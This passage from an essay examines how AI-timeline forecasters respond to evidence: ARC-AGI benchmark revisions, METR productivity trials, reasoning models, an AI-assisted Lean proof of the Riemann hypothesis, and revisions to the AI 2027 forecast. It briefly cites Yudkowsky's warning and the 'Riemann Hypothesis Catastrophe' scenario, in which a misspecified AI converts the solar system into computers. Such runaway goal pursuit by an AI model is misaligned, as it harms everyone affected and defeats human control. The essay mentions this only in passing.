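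There was also some reason to doubt the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training set, which would be 300 puzzles. That is far fewer than the millions Chollet had ruled out, but OpenAI shared no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. A leak looks less likely. With the smaller amount of computing, o3 scored 82.8% on puzzles available online and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, so most of its success did not depend on having seen the questions. A stronger reason for doubt was Chollet's report, in the same post, that a combination of programs that used little computing and were built for the competition could now score 81% on the private set. None of these programs was a general intelligence, so ARC-AGI-1 had been easier to beat with specialized methods than he had hoped.

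The post also said that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Most of the written record supports Chollet on this. He had hedged in 2019 and again in the full interview, and he claimed to have repeated the point dozens of times in 2024. Someone who had heard only the clip could fairly feel cheated. But Chollet took the failed forecast as a reason to change his mind about what AI could do, which people who move goalposts generally avoid.

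He then gave a new standard: AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Passing a single benchmark cannot show that AI has met that standard. Each time AI passes one, somebody has to look for another, and a determined designer might always find one. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the gap it tries to measure is "definitionally a moving target".

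### Two replacements

Chollet promised a second version of ARC-AGI before o3 beat the original, so the dates don't support the suspicion that he built harder puzzles only because of o3's success. He made the promise in the June 2024 interview, because he had found that some puzzles resembled each other and others might resemble material online. In the post reporting o3's result, he wrote that ARC-AGI-2 had been in the works since 2022 and mentioned a third version for the first time, saying that work on it had started. Both came out after o3's result, ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's list of announcements.

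| Version | Public mention, at the latest | Release | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2024 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2024 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The contest winners had limited computing power, and designers choose the tasks for a new benchmark partly because current systems fail them. Low scores at release are therefore almost guaranteed whether timelines are short or long, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. How long the scores stay low is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than fifteen months, since Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% by June 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months.

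Unlike the first two versions, ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The organisers included a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish it at the first attempt, which is what they mean when they say that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark. A system's score on each level depends on how many moves it makes compared with a person. The formula squares the ratio, so a system that needs twenty moves where the person needs ten gets a quarter of the credit. The organisers also wrote down beforehand that beating the benchmark would mean matching human efficiency, on average, across private games that the system had never seen.

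While a preview of ARC-AGI-3 was running in 2025, the project's website stated, as quoted by The Decoder, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The gap was still very large in spring 2026. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Astra's score depended on the software around the model, called a harness. At launch the organisers had refused to use a harness for official scores, arguing that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups they now use. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it decides to keep, and Astra scored 62.7%. The other uses the memory features provided by the model's developer, and Astra scored 99.9%. It beat the human baseline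 on 96% of levels. The organisers did change the rules around the time of the result, but the change made AI look better and the gap they had been advertising look smaller. GPT-6.2's 100% in the table also appears to come from the more generous set-up.

OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that news coverage, including its own, had compared that score with the 7.8% OpenAI's previous model got using the standard set-up. The fair comparison was between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a huge jump. Reporters also found that OpenAI had changed five scores in its announcement after publishing it. One was a rival's result on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some of the changes favoured competitors, and scores do vary between evaluation runs. Even so, a company that chooses the testing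 conditions after seeing the scores has much the same freedom as a sceptic who chooses an objection after seeing them.

The organisers wrote that they had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games. They still declined to call Astra AGI, noting that they had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet also said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

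The organisers have slightly narrowed their account of what the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now calls it "passive fluid intelligence", whereas Chollet called it "a general form of fluid intelligence" in 2019. "Passive" is accurate, since solving a grid puzzle requires no exploration, but the qualification would have been more useful in 2019, before the results were known.

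### Excuses for a low score

Short-timeline forecasters also discounted tests that AI failed, arguing that the person running the test had prompted the model badly, that the model was out of date, or that the tasks were unlike real ones.

Prompting can make a real difference. Before Patel interviewed Chollet, two of his friends insisted that a language model could solve ARC and stayed up overnight trying to prove it. They reported 25% on the public puzzles after giving Claude worked examples, changing how the grids were written, and having it produce code. That was well above what people had been getting, but still far below 80%, and Claude might have seen the puzzles before.

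A clever prompt may also contain much of the solution. While developing ARC-AGI-3, the organisers hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. If bad prompting explains a low score, a better prompt should also work on tasks its author has never seen. The developer-made set-up that took Astra to 99.9% passes this test more convincingly, because it consists of general memory features and nobody designed it around particular games.

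The excuse that a better model will pass the test is harder to check, because a better model is always coming. Patel suggested in 2024 that models trained on images from the start would soon see the patterns in ARC much more easily. Chollet replied that language models had no trouble reading the grids, since they could solve variations of puzzles they had trained on. He seems to have been right about this. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored only about 10%, and in spring 2026 the organisers still found that models without step-by-step reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Yet Patel was right that models would soon solve the test, so an excuse that names the wrong improvement can still lead to a better forecast than the sceptic's.

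Some forecasters on that side accepted a disappointing result. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that AI might advance very fast in 2025, perhaps enough for models to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. That month, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that this had not happened. Progress had probably been somewhat faster than in the past, but without very large jumps. Because he could say what the fast case would have looked like, he did not need to argue about whether the test was fair.

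### METR's trial of experienced developers

The most awkward result of 2025 for people who expected short timelines came from a randomized trial of programmers doing their ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers, who worked at METR, randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a popular code editor with AI built in.

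Before they began, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut that time by about 20%, according to the slides by Becker and colleagues. In fact, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the uncertainty was large, with a range from 2% to 39% longer.

Many people had reasons to discount the slowdown. The study tested only sixteen programmers, using the tools of early 2025. They were experts working on code they knew well, where an AI assistant has least to add. All of this was clear from the design, and METR had chosen the group deliberately, so it was fair to say that the slowdown might not apply to beginners or to new projects. These objections do much less to explain away the other finding, that people who use AI every day can be wrong about whether it helps them. Anyone whose short timelines rested partly on programmers'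 enthusiasm should have trusted that enthusiasm less.

One developer wrote, in a blog post that borrowed the study's title, that the result contradicted their experience of a month of intensive AI-assisted coding. The developer wondered whether they had been too caught up in the enthusiasm for AI, then pointed to the study's small sample. They also noted that plenty of sceptics were saying "I told you so". Few of those sceptics can have predicted such a large slowdown, since the programmers who took part hadn't.

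METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to exclude a slowdown of up to 9%.

The bigger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thought its figures understated the benefit but couldn't say by how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warned readers that the update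 did not show an 18% boost, despite some posts claiming it did.

The excuse that the tools were old has therefore held up fairly well. METR concluded that programmers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and its November report on Anthropic supports the same conclusion. A short-timeline forecaster who said in July 2025 that better tools would reverse the slowdown within a year or two deserves some credit, and more than one who said only that the study was unrepresentative, because that would have been just as easy to say if the tools had never improved. A long-timeline forecaster can't keep citing the 19% slowdown as if it described AI today.

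### Whether usefulness was always the point

After AI systems have passed enough tests, a long-timeline forecaster can argue that the tests were all narrow and that what counts is whether AI can do useful work. Gary Marcus responded to Astra roughly like this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but not proof of AGI, and suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

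This argument has a lot of merit. Chess needed much less general intelligence than people had thought, and METR's trial shows that people can badly misjudge how useful AI is. The usual reply is that few people said so beforehand. Patel recalled that the young researchers who made the MMLU and MATH benchmarks had meant them as tests of AGI, and that models saturated both within a few years. If almost everyone treats a test as important until AI passes it, the later claim that it was narrow looks somewhat self-serving.

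The reply doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and some people had made the argument before the result was known. In spring 2025, when the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, one long-timeline forecaster wrote that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI, though it would be a step in that direction, while several years of low scores would suggest slow or no progress. By that standard the result could count either way, and the scores above 90% in 2026 counted as a step toward AGI.

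It is harder to defend someone who relied on ARC while the scores were low and turned to usefulness once they rose, because the two standards conflict. Chollet told Patel that adding knowledge to a language model made it more useful without making it any more intelligent, so in his view a system could do a great deal of paid work and still be no closer to AGI. Low ARC scores should therefore never have been much comfort to people who care mainly about paid work. If Astra struggles in an office, that shouldn't much reassure anyone who agrees with Chollet.

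To use the argument fairly, a forecaster has to say which work would count and how to measure it before AI can do it. METR's experience suggests doing this early, because by the time the question became interesting, many of the programmers would no longer work without AI for long enough to measure its effect.

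## Crediting progress to a different cause

A forecaster can also accept a test and its score, and dispute only what produced the result. A sceptic who expected language models to stall can say that the system that succeeded was more than a language model. Someone who expected progress to come from bigger models can say, when the biggest one disappoints, that size was never the important part. Either may be right about the cause, but that doesn't settle whether or how they should revise their forecast.

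Suppose someone in 2024 thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and then learns that bigger training runs are improving models less than expected. They had given that result a probability of 0.3 if short timelines are right and 0.6 if long ones are, so their probability of short timelines falls from 50% to 33%. They also learn that a new training method works very well, which they had thought 0.8 likely under short timelines and 0.3 under long ones, so their probability rises to 57%. If they had counted only the new method, they would have ended at 73%, and if they had counted only the disappointing result, they would have stayed at 33%. A forecaster can legitimately credit progress to a different cause as long as they also update on having been wrong about the old one.

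### From bigger models to longer reasoning

Until 2024, the main way to improve a language model was pretraining. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then repeat the process with a larger network, more text and more chips. Prediction error falls fairly regularly, roughly as a small power of the computing used. If that power is 0.05, close to what OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, ten times as much computing lowers the error by only 11%. Developers therefore expected diminishing returns from the start. Results would have been disappointing if error fell less than the curve implied, or if the same fall in error produced a smaller gain in ability. People arguing about a "wall" in late 2024 seldom said which they meant.

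The bad news persuaded some insiders. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote scale, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. Many sceptics went further. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* described their view, which it associated with Gary Marcus, that the limits are permanent and the industry will probably never recover its investment, so superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

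By then OpenAI had released an early version of o1, which relied on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to correct ones. The model also does better when it has longer to think, so users can pay more for a better answer to a particular question. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3 and attributed its gains to more reinforcement learning.

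People arguing for short timelines very quickly began to base their case on the new method. Jason Wei of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *o3, Oh My*, pointed out that only three months separated o1 from o3 and predicted that progress would be "way faster" than with pretraining, which had produced a new model every year or two. The narrator of a video called *o3 - wow* thought the wall might never have existed, and that we might get AGI without ever getting GPT-5.

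Some people had named the new cause before it produced results. Patel told Chollet in June 2024 that many believers in bigger models expected the missing ability to adapt to be fairly easy to add. That same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, which listed longer thinking alongside larger training runs among the gains still to come. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, written on the day of o3's announcement, could quote its author's claim from earlier that month that progress had become "increasingly illegible" instead of stalling. None of them changed their explanation after the fact, unlike somebody who argued in 2023 that a big enough GPT would be AGI and in 2025 that reasoning had always been what mattered.

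### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model and the closest thing to a public test of pretraining alone. Sam Altman warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks. Marcus called it a "nothing burger". It scored far below o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

This comparison supports the short-timeline forecasters' account of the cause, since the model with the new training did far better than the larger one. It also supports Marcus, who had said that size would not produce reliable reasoning. Anyone who had expected AGI from size alone should have moved their date later.

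In August OpenAI released GPT-5. The name had led people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many felt let down. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Defenders of short timelines reasonably answered that GPT-5 was not a test of a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

But GPT-5 was a test of the new method, which supporters had said would bring fast progress. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and seventeen minutes. That matched the recent trend and was well short of the eight hours Greenblatt had considered possible by then. It is hard to explain away GPT-4.5's results by its lack of reasoning and GPT-5's by its lack of size without also claiming that AGI needs both, and saying roughly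 when a model with both will exist and what it should be able to do.

### What the new method was supposed to achieve

The switch to reasoning models led to more checkable predictions than most changes of explanation do. In one online discussion, a sceptic listed ways the models could still prove to be only marginal progress: reinforcement learning might merely draw out abilities the pretrained model already had, scale poorly, or work only where answers are easy to verify.

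Epoch AI released FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. No model had solved more than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had forecast scores for the end of 2025, with a median of 25% and an 80% chance of a score between 14% and 60%. o3 scored 25.2% in December 2024, which Besiroglu said was about a year earlier than his median forecast. Because he had written that forecast down, nobody could later claim that the score hadn't surprised him.

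Mowshowitz was impressed but thought the three-month gap between o1 and o3 made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI had delayed o1 for safety testing and announced o3 before testing it, so he put the real gap at four or five months. The company had also let o3 spend more than $1,000 on some tasks, a trick that nobody could repeat many times. He expected the next jump of that size to take substantially longer unless o3 sped up research. GPT-5's fairly ordinary gains fit his forecast better than Wei's.

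In mathematics, though, the successes continued. In July 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The sceptic's third worry came closest to being right in 2025, when the gains mostly stayed in mathematics and code. The strong coding models of February 2026 made short timelines popular again, but computers can check code too, so these models did little to settle whether the method would work on messier jobs.

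### Marcus and hybrid systems

Marcus prefers a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, over a pure language model. Neural networks learn patterns from examples, while symbolic programs, such as calculators and proof checkers, follow explicit rules written by people. In a neurosymbolic system, for instance, a network might suggest steps in a proof and a symbolic program might check them.

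Marcus recommended such combinations long before they did well. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that researchers need not abandon neural networks but should treat them as one tool among many. A few years later, in an exchange quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he granted that newer versions of GPT were more likely to get any given example right but saw no reason to think the underlying problem was going away.

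In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its hybrid mathematics system had reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad. Davis and Marcus later explained in *AlphaGeometry2* that it was really two unrelated systems, one for geometry and one for everything else. Marcus saw the result as support for his programme, with some justification. But in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he also predicted that the approach behind ChatGPT "will soon flame out", though not disappear completely.

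In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, an essay from July 2025, he credited the success of two systems descended from that approach, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, to the symbolic tools they could use. A critic accused him of retreating to a weaker claim, since he had spent years calling language models the wrong approach and now treated a language model that runs code as a vindication. Someone else replied with the passage from 2018.

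The passage shows that Marcus never wanted to abandon neural networks, but it doesn't vindicate his 2024 forecast. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to write and run code in 2023, so if a language model with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, ChatGPT was already neurosymbolic when Marcus predicted that its approach would flame out.

Removing the tools is a more direct test of what they contribute. At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, whereas the hybrid had reached only silver the year before. Marcus could reply that automatic checkers, which are symbolic, had probably helped to train those models. That may be true, but it would make nearly every reasoning model a hybrid, and we would then learn little from the success of hybrids. His claim would be stronger if he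 named a current system he considers purely neural and a task it will still fail in two years.

### Two readings of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, we could add up these probabilities to get the expected number of primes between 1 and n. The hypothesis is that the true number never differs from the expected number by much more than the square root of n.

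On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof, about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, is correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the theorem was exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that the proof passed several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

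Marcus accepted the result, as he had in May when he called an OpenAI model's solution to an old geometry problem "clearly impressive", but he disagrees about the cause. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the work throughout and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude also had Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in a field like medicine. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

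Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, had almost the opposite reaction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously capable AI. After earlier successes, people could reasonably wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but he thinks that explanation no longer works. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might soon produce one.

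Both men say they saw something coming, and both have some record to support it. Marcus cites a 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. He also made three predictions just before OpenAI presented o3 and explained them the next day. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect in 2025*, he bet that o3 would at best be reliable on only some kinds of problem. It might work where developers could invent many practice problems beforehand, and fail in open-ended fields. This forecast held up well in 2025. The essay emphasized practice data more than formal proof, but the two are closely related, because invented problems are much more useful for training when a program can check the answers.

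Yudkowsky's record of treating a solution to the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign is shorter than three decades. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which he named solving the problem as a dangerous threshold. He deserves credit for giving nearly two years' notice, but older literature used the hypothesis differently. The *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a scenario that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do it. The danger there comes from a badly chosen goal, and it would exist even if the AI never found a proof.

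Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. The forecast date on Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether AI's Olympiad gold put a proof clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). So even if Marcus is right about the cause, the date is still surprising.

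The comparison with Deep Blue settles little. Two months earlier, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". According to Scientific American, he meant a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. The comparison also fits Claude poorly, because IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people use for programming and many other tasks. Lean and Mathlib are specialized, as Marcus says, but they were only part of the system.

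It is also unclear how much Lean helped to find the proof. Lean checks arguments but does not by itself come up with them. Alpöge describes discovering the argument and formalizing it as separate achievements, and says he released only the Lean version because he had not yet mastered enough of the surrounding mathematics to write a proper paper. Claude may have used Lean along the way to discard bad ideas, which would strengthen Marcus's point. But Lean's role in giving mathematicians confidence in the result is much clearer than its role in producing the ideas.

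Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. In his note, Alpöge describes several ideas he considers new, including a suggestion from Claude that he expected would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### How much help a mathematician may give

Most of the dispute is about how much a human could contribute before the proof stopped counting as AI's, which neither side had specified. Both sides can quote Alpöge's account. He had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogy. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him, and he was out of his element in some of the mathematics it used. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result that OpenAI had announced.

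Different written rules would give different verdicts on the collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a prediction-market question with a deadline at the end of 2025, would have counted an AI that only wrote out a proof found by a human. Apart from the deadline, Alpöge and Claude would have satisfied it easily. They would have failed First Proof, a test of unpublished problems from research mathematicians, because it forbids human mathematical input. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians who set up First Proof, explained the difficulty with collaborations: "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six of the ten problems.

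An unreleased version of Claude had also attempted the Riemann hypothesis itself with almost no help. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that a staff member asked it to try the problem. It failed, but it improved a bound on the share of the relevant numbers, called zeros, that satisfy the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the checking to 60 copies of itself, while the people supervising it did little more than tell it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

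Claude failed in August with encouragement and succeeded in November with Alpöge. This is some evidence for Marcus's view, but it is weaker than it seems because Alpöge started from OpenAI's October result, which was not available in August, and the model may also have improved. Nobody can rerun the experiment properly now that the proof is public. A fair test of whether AI needs a guide like Alpöge would use another famous open problem and forbid mathematical hints from the start.

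### Which explanations led to new successes

The move from pretraining to reasoning models meets Lakatos's standard of making new predictions that come true, though it does poorly on work that is hard to check. Its supporters expected rapid gains soon after the method appeared. Those gains came in mathematics, but supporters were wrong about how quickly they would spread to everyday jobs.

Marcus's claim that hybrids are responsible has become so broad that it is hard to think of a successful system it would exclude. His other explanation, about verifiable fields, is much better, because he used it to predict where progress would be slow, and he was right for at least a year.

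Yudkowsky agrees with much of that second claim, since he too expects the fastest progress where people can test the answers. The Riemann proof therefore does little to show which of them is right on this point. They disagree about how much valuable work is testable, and especially about whether AI research is. METR's November report that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress supports Yudkowsky's view, though it covers only one company. Marcus gives biology, business and robotics as examples of fields where the methods should help little. If AI produces results in those fields that specialists consider as important as this proof, he will have been wrong about both the cause and the pace of progress. He has not said how many years without such a result would prove him right.

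## Moving the date after a missed prediction

A forecaster can accept the test, the score and the cause, and still defend a failed prediction by saying it will come true later. Many of Tetlock's experts did this when they claimed that only their timing was off. Readers are right to be wary, because nobody can show that a forecast of "a few years from now" was wrong if the date keeps moving. But honest forecasters also have to move their dates as time passes, and they can calculate how far with simple arithmetic.

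### How far a date should slip on its own

Suppose someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and puts the median five years away. The yearly chance must be about 13%, because the chance of five years in a row without AGI is then 0.87 to the fifth power, or about 50%. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 13% and the median is still five years away. The forecaster has therefore made no mistake by moving the median date one year later.

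If a forecaster expects AGI between the start of 2025 and the start of 2035, with every year equally likely, the median is the start of 2030. After two years without AGI, eight years remain and the median is the start of 2031, so it has moved by only one year in two.

If a forecaster gave a probability of F to arrival in a period that has now passed without it, their new median is the date by which they used to put the chance of arrival at 50% + F/2. For example, a forecaster who thought arrival equally likely at any time from the start of 2025 to the start of 2035 gave the first two years a 20% chance. If those years pass without arrival, the median moves from the start of 2030 to the start of 2031, the date by which the forecaster used to put the chance at 60%.

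A forecast date can also move back by more time than has passed. Someone might give 15% to each year from 2025 to 2028, in case current methods are enough to reach AGI, and spread the other 40% evenly over the following forty years, in case they aren't. The median is then in spring 2028. If 2025 and 2026 pass without AGI, the median moves to the end of 2033, more than five years later, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived. Anyone who saw only the two medians would probably suspect the forecaster of changing the prediction to avoid admitting a mistake.

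This doesn't justify moving the date indefinitely. If the yearly chance of AGI is 13%, there is a 25% chance that ten years will pass without it and a 6% chance that twenty will. Someone who has said "five years away" for twenty years may have calculated the date correctly every time, but by then they should doubt the 13%.

Moving the date later is suspicious when the change is larger than the forecaster's published probabilities imply and the forecaster names no evidence for the difference. Moving it earlier always requires evidence, because time passing without the event can only push the median later.

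### The dates behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept an unusually full record of how their forecasts changed. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April, the end of 2029 in August, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's median was 2031 in April, 2033 in July, 2035 in November, and January 2035 at the start of 2026.

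The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Most of this movement was a change of mind. Nine months without AGI would have moved their medians by nine months if they had assumed a constant yearly chance of its arrival, and probably by less under their real forecasts, since neither thought AGI was likely in 2025. For instance, if Kokotajlo had given AGI a 6% chance of arriving in the rest of that year, his new median would have been the date by which he had previously given it a 53% chance, probably only a few months after his old median.

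Both men gave reasons at the time or soon after. In August, Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's account of that year's slower progress, and in November he said events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland moved his date in July because of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down and because he had corrected mistakes in the team's forecasting model. He told AXRP that outside critics had pointed out some of these mistakes. He moved his date again in November, after seeing early results from the replacement model.

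These changes look more like concessions than excuses. In January 2025 Kokotajlo thought AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later he thought it was about five, so he had lengthened the wait rather than just restarting it. He had also lowered his probability for the original date. In early 2026, Lifland believed Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

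The team said it had never changed its broader claims, including that AGI might come soon and that nobody can confidently name the year. These claims are much safer, because almost no result in 2025 could have counted against them.

### The year in the title

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back the forecast in *AI 2027*. The project agreed that its forecasts had changed but said the newspapers had misstated by how much. Some had compared 2027, the year the team had previously considered most likely, with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. The Washington Post had also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median, around 2030. Several newspapers had attributed a forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings and had a note beside it identifying them as his.

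Comparing median with median and mode with mode gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to around 2030, and his mode from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029. The passage of time can't explain the change in the mode. When a year passes without AGI, the probabilities of all the remaining years rise by the same proportion, so the most likely year stays the same until it is over, and 2027 had not begun in early 2026. Anyone who defends the scenario by pointing to the mode should accept that the mode also moved later.

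Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had already explained this distinction on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the day the scenario came out. *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that other members of the team had later dates. They had kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the probability was on something slower.

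Critics replied that the title encouraged the simpler reading. One argued that more disclaimers would not have helped, because a detailed story with footnotes and many pages of supporting research looked far more certain than its authors were. The same critic worried that people might dismiss the risks of AI altogether if nothing in the story had come true by 2028. A member of the team agreed that this was a reasonable concern and wrote that perhaps they should have rewritten the scenario around a later year once Kokotajlo's median changed.

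Lifland also told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. Some were annoyed to learn that the date wasn't the median forecast. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and he thought many readers had still moved in the right direction by taking an early arrival seriously.

The launch-day post is good evidence that nobody introduced the mode to escape a failed prediction. But the critics are right about the title. A year on the cover attracts readers whom a probability distribution would not, and the team chose it knowing that its lead author's median was later. The team benefited from the attention, so it can't blame readers too much for remembering the year.

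### How the team graded its own predictions

Because the scenario describes 2025 in some detail, its authors could check it before 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each of the scenario's numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged the results by category and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

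The score depended on the choice of average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to give each category equal weight because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of what AI could do. They made this choice after the results were in, but it lowered their own score.

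Some of the misses were clear. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, up from 72%. The best score by then was 74.5%, and by the end of the year it was only 81%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

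The prediction about how much AI speeds up software research scored badly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. It lowered that estimate after METR's trial of programmers, which appeared after the scenario. By the end of the year, the group explained, the speed-up had risen only to about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning. The group counted this against itself, though it could have argued that only the growth mattered.

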